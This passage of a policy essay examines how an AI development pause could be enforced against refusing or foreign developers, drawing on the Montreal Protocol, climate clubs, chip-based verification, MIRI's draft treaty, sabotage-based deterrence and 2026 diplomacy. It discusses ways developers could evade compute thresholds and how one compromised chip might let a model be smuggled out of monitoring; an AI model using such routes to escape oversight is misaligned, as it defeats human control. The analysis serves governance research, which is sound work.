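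The hardest case is a developer that improves its models without a single large training run. It could fine-tune an existing model, train a smaller one on a larger model's answers, or let a finished model spend more time on each problem. Ansari lists these among the ways to avoid a threshold based on training compute. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per run would not stop a company from improving its model through 20 runs of 10²⁵ operations each, even though their total would be twice the limit.

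A limit on each developer's total compute would cover all of these methods, but it would also restrict harmless work. A developer that paused training would still need chips to serve its customers, and the same chips could run AI agents that do AI research. Officials who saw only the number of chip-hours could not tell these uses apart. They would need the developer's records, which a refuser would be unlikely to provide without a court order.

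## Developers beyond the reach of national law

An American court can order a developer in Texas to hand over its records, but not one in Beijing. A purely domestic fallback can therefore restrain local developers while a foreign one advances. Suppose American officials would stop every American refuser in time, but 40% of likely refusers are abroad and out of reach. The overall chance of stopping a refuser is then 0.6, too low for the nervous member that requires 0.7. To reach 0.7, officials would also need to stop a quarter of the foreign refusers.

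### Foreign companies and published weights

A foreign developer that refuses to cooperate is easiest to deal with when its own government would restrain it. Suppose the French developer Mistral abandoned a pause that American companies were observing. The US government could not order it to stop, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the EU AI Act. It and the Commission would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a refusal, because abandoning a voluntary pause does not break European law.

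A company whose government backs it is much harder to stop, since that government can supply money and chips and protect the company from foreign pressure. Outsiders may not know whether a government would back a reckless developer or restrain it. In November 2026 Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China might restrain a reckless developer, then, although such a statement is easy to make. A Chinese official could be just as unsure about the US government, which had punished Anthropic that year for keeping limits on military use.

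Once a developer has published a model's weights, pressure on the developer's government comes too late. Officials can order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Any countermeasure therefore has to work before publication, either by stopping the release or by deterring the developer.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. METR estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can handle, double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight one.

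An outsider three months behind the members would not catch up during a 30-day test. In a six-month pause, an outsider that kept up its pace would catch up halfway through and finish three months ahead. It might slow down, however, because some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger ones, and a pause would leave them with no newer models to copy.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

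Governments faced a similar problem in the 1980s with CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. If only some countries stop making a chemical, factories elsewhere can take over the business, a shift economists call *leakage*. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

The original text of the Montreal Protocol, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, ban imports of those products from non-members unless they objected to the list, and discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the chemicals. An amended version extended a ban on exporting the chemicals to non-members so that it covered every member from 1993, according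 to UNEP. A non-member could avoid the trade bans without joining if it obeyed the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it. An AI agreement could likewise exempt a country from trade bans if it accepted inspections but did not want to sign.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that these measures changed countries' behaviour without members ever having to impose them. Outsiders believed the threat because cutting off trade would have benefited members by reducing leakage. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the pressure also grew as the protocol spread, because each new member shrank the market left to the countries outside, until staying out made little sense.

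*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) argues that using trade in this way creates, at best, a coordination game, in which a country wants to join if enough others do. As an invented example, suppose joining costs a country 3 and each member's trade ban costs an outsider 1. A country then gains by joining once there are more than three members. This is the cascade of departures in reverse, and it can't start until the first few countries join for some other reason.

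The Montreal Protocol also paid countries to join. India, which was planning to expand its use of CFCs, resisted at first. Rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett adds that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. AI developers lack that last advantage, because a developer that holds back its best model has no replacement to sell.

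Offers without a penalty have a worse record. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if the United States and other industrial countries did the same. It had made similar offers in 1992 and before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the other countries had turned down both. Barrett expected little from the 2007 offer. AI developers that promise to pause if their rivals do are making a similar offer.

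### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how large a trade penalty would have to be to make countries join a climate club. Members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country joins if the penalty for staying out exceeds the gain, and the club is stable if no group of countries would do better by joining or leaving.

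If the United States joined a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton, it would spend $11.6 billion a year more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. If the club also had a 4% tariff on outsiders, staying out would cost the United States $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would earn it $36.7 billion because it could levy the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Joining would then be the better choice by $44.1 billion.

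Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price per ton | What the club achieved |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joined at a tariff of about 2–3% |
| $50 | Over 90% of the possible gains, at a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | Little more than countries would do alone, except near the highest tariff tested (10%) |

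The climate club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff doesn't. When few countries join, their tariffs also do little damage to those outside. An AI club would probably have the same problem. A trade penalty that persuades a country to accept 30-day tests of its models may be far too small to make it accept a six-month pause.

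In a simplified version of Nordhaus's model, with identical countries and no penalties, stable coalitions have only two or three members. Coalitions that small could do little to cut global emissions, but an agreement between two or three countries could cover nearly all of today's frontier AI developers.

Nordhaus offered the simulations as an extended example, not as a draft treaty, and assumed that outsiders would not retaliate.

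### What an AI club could withhold

The most credible penalty is one that members would be glad to impose. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that most sanctions hurt both sides, but a tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. Barring an outsider's AI models from members' markets would similarly benefit members, because customers who lost access to those models would buy from members instead. The ban would also limit what members lose by deferring, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans limited leakage.

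Such a ban would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers much more than one that earns most of its money at home or lives on state funding. It would also be hard to enforce against published weights. Large companies would probably obey it, but a hacker or a small firm could run a downloaded copy unnoticed.

Withholding chips costs the seller money, and the United States already withholds many from China, so it has less left to threaten. Restrictions that apply whatever China does give it no reason to join an agreement, so Washington would have to offer to restore supplies in return for inspections. Trump suggested in November that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That offer could give China an incentive to join if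 the sales depended on its conduct instead of the passage of time.

The assumption that outsiders won't retaliate clearly fails for China. In November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rule. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Barrett warned that more severe threats are usually less credible, and that blunt trade penalties could start a trade war. Penalties may also tempt members to weaken an agreement so that they never face them.

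Trade penalties could probably bring a mid-sized country into an agreement if its developers need foreign chips and customers, but they are unlikely to force China or the United States to accept a long pause. Those two would need to want an agreement already, and each would still need a way to trust the other to keep it.

### Verification backed by retaliation

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how two rival blocs could check each other's compliance using tamper-proof AI chips like those described in the previous section. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and would station inspectors from each bloc at the factories. If the blocs could not agree on a design, each could supply its own security processor for every device, and a device would lock if its two processors' outputs differed. Intelligence agencies would look for secret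 factories and stockpiles.

Testers would also examine a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a country slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 10% for 100 devices, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000, so sampling is good at catching a country that wants to train a large model in secret but poor at catching a smaller theft. Aarne and Petrie concede that smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised device. They argue that the other layers of checking would catch some of what sampling misses, and that small amounts of hidden computing power would probably not prevent control over the most powerful models.

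Chips and inspectors can detect cheating, but someone still has to respond to it. Aarne and Petrie assume that countries would deter detectable attacks by retaliating. The simplest retaliation is to withdraw from the agreement and resume development. Nordhaus would class this as an *internal* penalty because it uses only the choices already in the game, unlike an *external* penalty such as a tariff, which brings in something unrelated.

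The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows when withdrawal is enough. Suppose two countries play it every six months. Both get 3 in each round if they comply. A country that cheats gets 4 once, after which its rival withdraws and both get 1 from then on. If a country values each round at a fraction d of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

which works out as d ≥ 1/3. Most governments probably care about the next six months at least that much. But if six months of secret training were worth 10 instead of 4, d would have to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If the lead were permanent, no value of d would help, because the rival would have nothing left to threaten. That is the main weakness of relying on withdrawal: it works worst when cheating is most valuable. It also does nothing about a country that never joined.

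### A treaty that covers non-parties

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities.

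The draft addresses non-parties much more directly than the verification proposal does. Members could take "protective actions" against any country, whether or not it had signed, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by force.

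The obvious objection is that a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, a principle that Nordhaus traces to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. A country would regard an attack on its data centre to enforce a treaty it had rejected as an act of war, and might strike back. The evidence behind the attack could also be wrong. In the earlier trigger example, only 27% of positive results from a single test were correct, which would be a very poor basis for an air strike.

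MIRI's draft tries to limit these dangers by making protective actions a last resort and requiring them to be necessary and proportionate. The draft also concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. If the United States and China agreed to it, however, few other countries could seriously challenge it, and sanctions might be enough to stop those that tried. The provision on force would be most dangerous if one of the two stayed out.

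### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival close to dominating the world through superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project. Because each side expects this, both should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

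Sabotage could begin with espionage and covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. It doesn't depend on an agreement, so a developer can't escape it by refusing to sign one. It doesn't work against a published model, however, because destroying the data centre where the model was trained leaves every copy intact.

Critics object that countries are much more likely to misread each other under the sabotage proposal than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which it can usually detect. The sabotage proposal requires a country to attack first, relying on intelligence reports about its rival's progress. It might mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance, or wait too long because the real project was hidden. The target might also mistake an accidental failure for sabotage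 and hit back. Once two nuclear powers are attacking each other's infrastructure, neither can be sure where the other will stop.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments can reduce these risks by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, as nuclear rivals did. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. These precautions are sensible, but inspections require much of the cooperation that the proposal was meant to work without.

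Sabotage would also do little to reassure a company deciding whether to keep deferring, because governments keep secret their ability to sabotage foreign data centres. A board in San Francisco could hardly plan a six-month pause around an attack that might never happen and that might start a war if it did.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, in Paris and online, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to give access to qualified independent evaluators and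 to build ways to interrupt their models. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help expose a secret training run.

Macron announced that "everyone" had made commitments, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but "everyone" meant only the participants. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Macron's office announced the signatures of the seven participating companies, which included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but ABC Color did not list China among the governments present. Macron's office mentioned no timetable or sanctions, so a developer that stays out seems to lose at most some goodwill.

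Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reported that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for oversight. Oversight could detect the violations that enforcement would act on, but the appeal included no consequences for a country that failed or refused an inspection. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

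The talks between the United States and China matter more, because no fallback against a Chinese or American developer can work well without that developer's own government. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent described a formal dialogue with an "incident line", and hoped the two sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). The line would carry no penalties, but it could make sabotage and accidents less dangerous, since a government whose systems had failed could ask its rival for an explanation before striking back.

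When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump said at the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That makes the United States very unlikely to sign anything like MIRI's treaty, or even to join a climate-style club for AI, while Trump is president.

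None of these three initiatives includes enforcement. The American chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting is enforced, but it applies to companies because they are Chinese. A Beijing developer that accepted every test and pause its American rivals observed would face the same restrictions as one that refused them.
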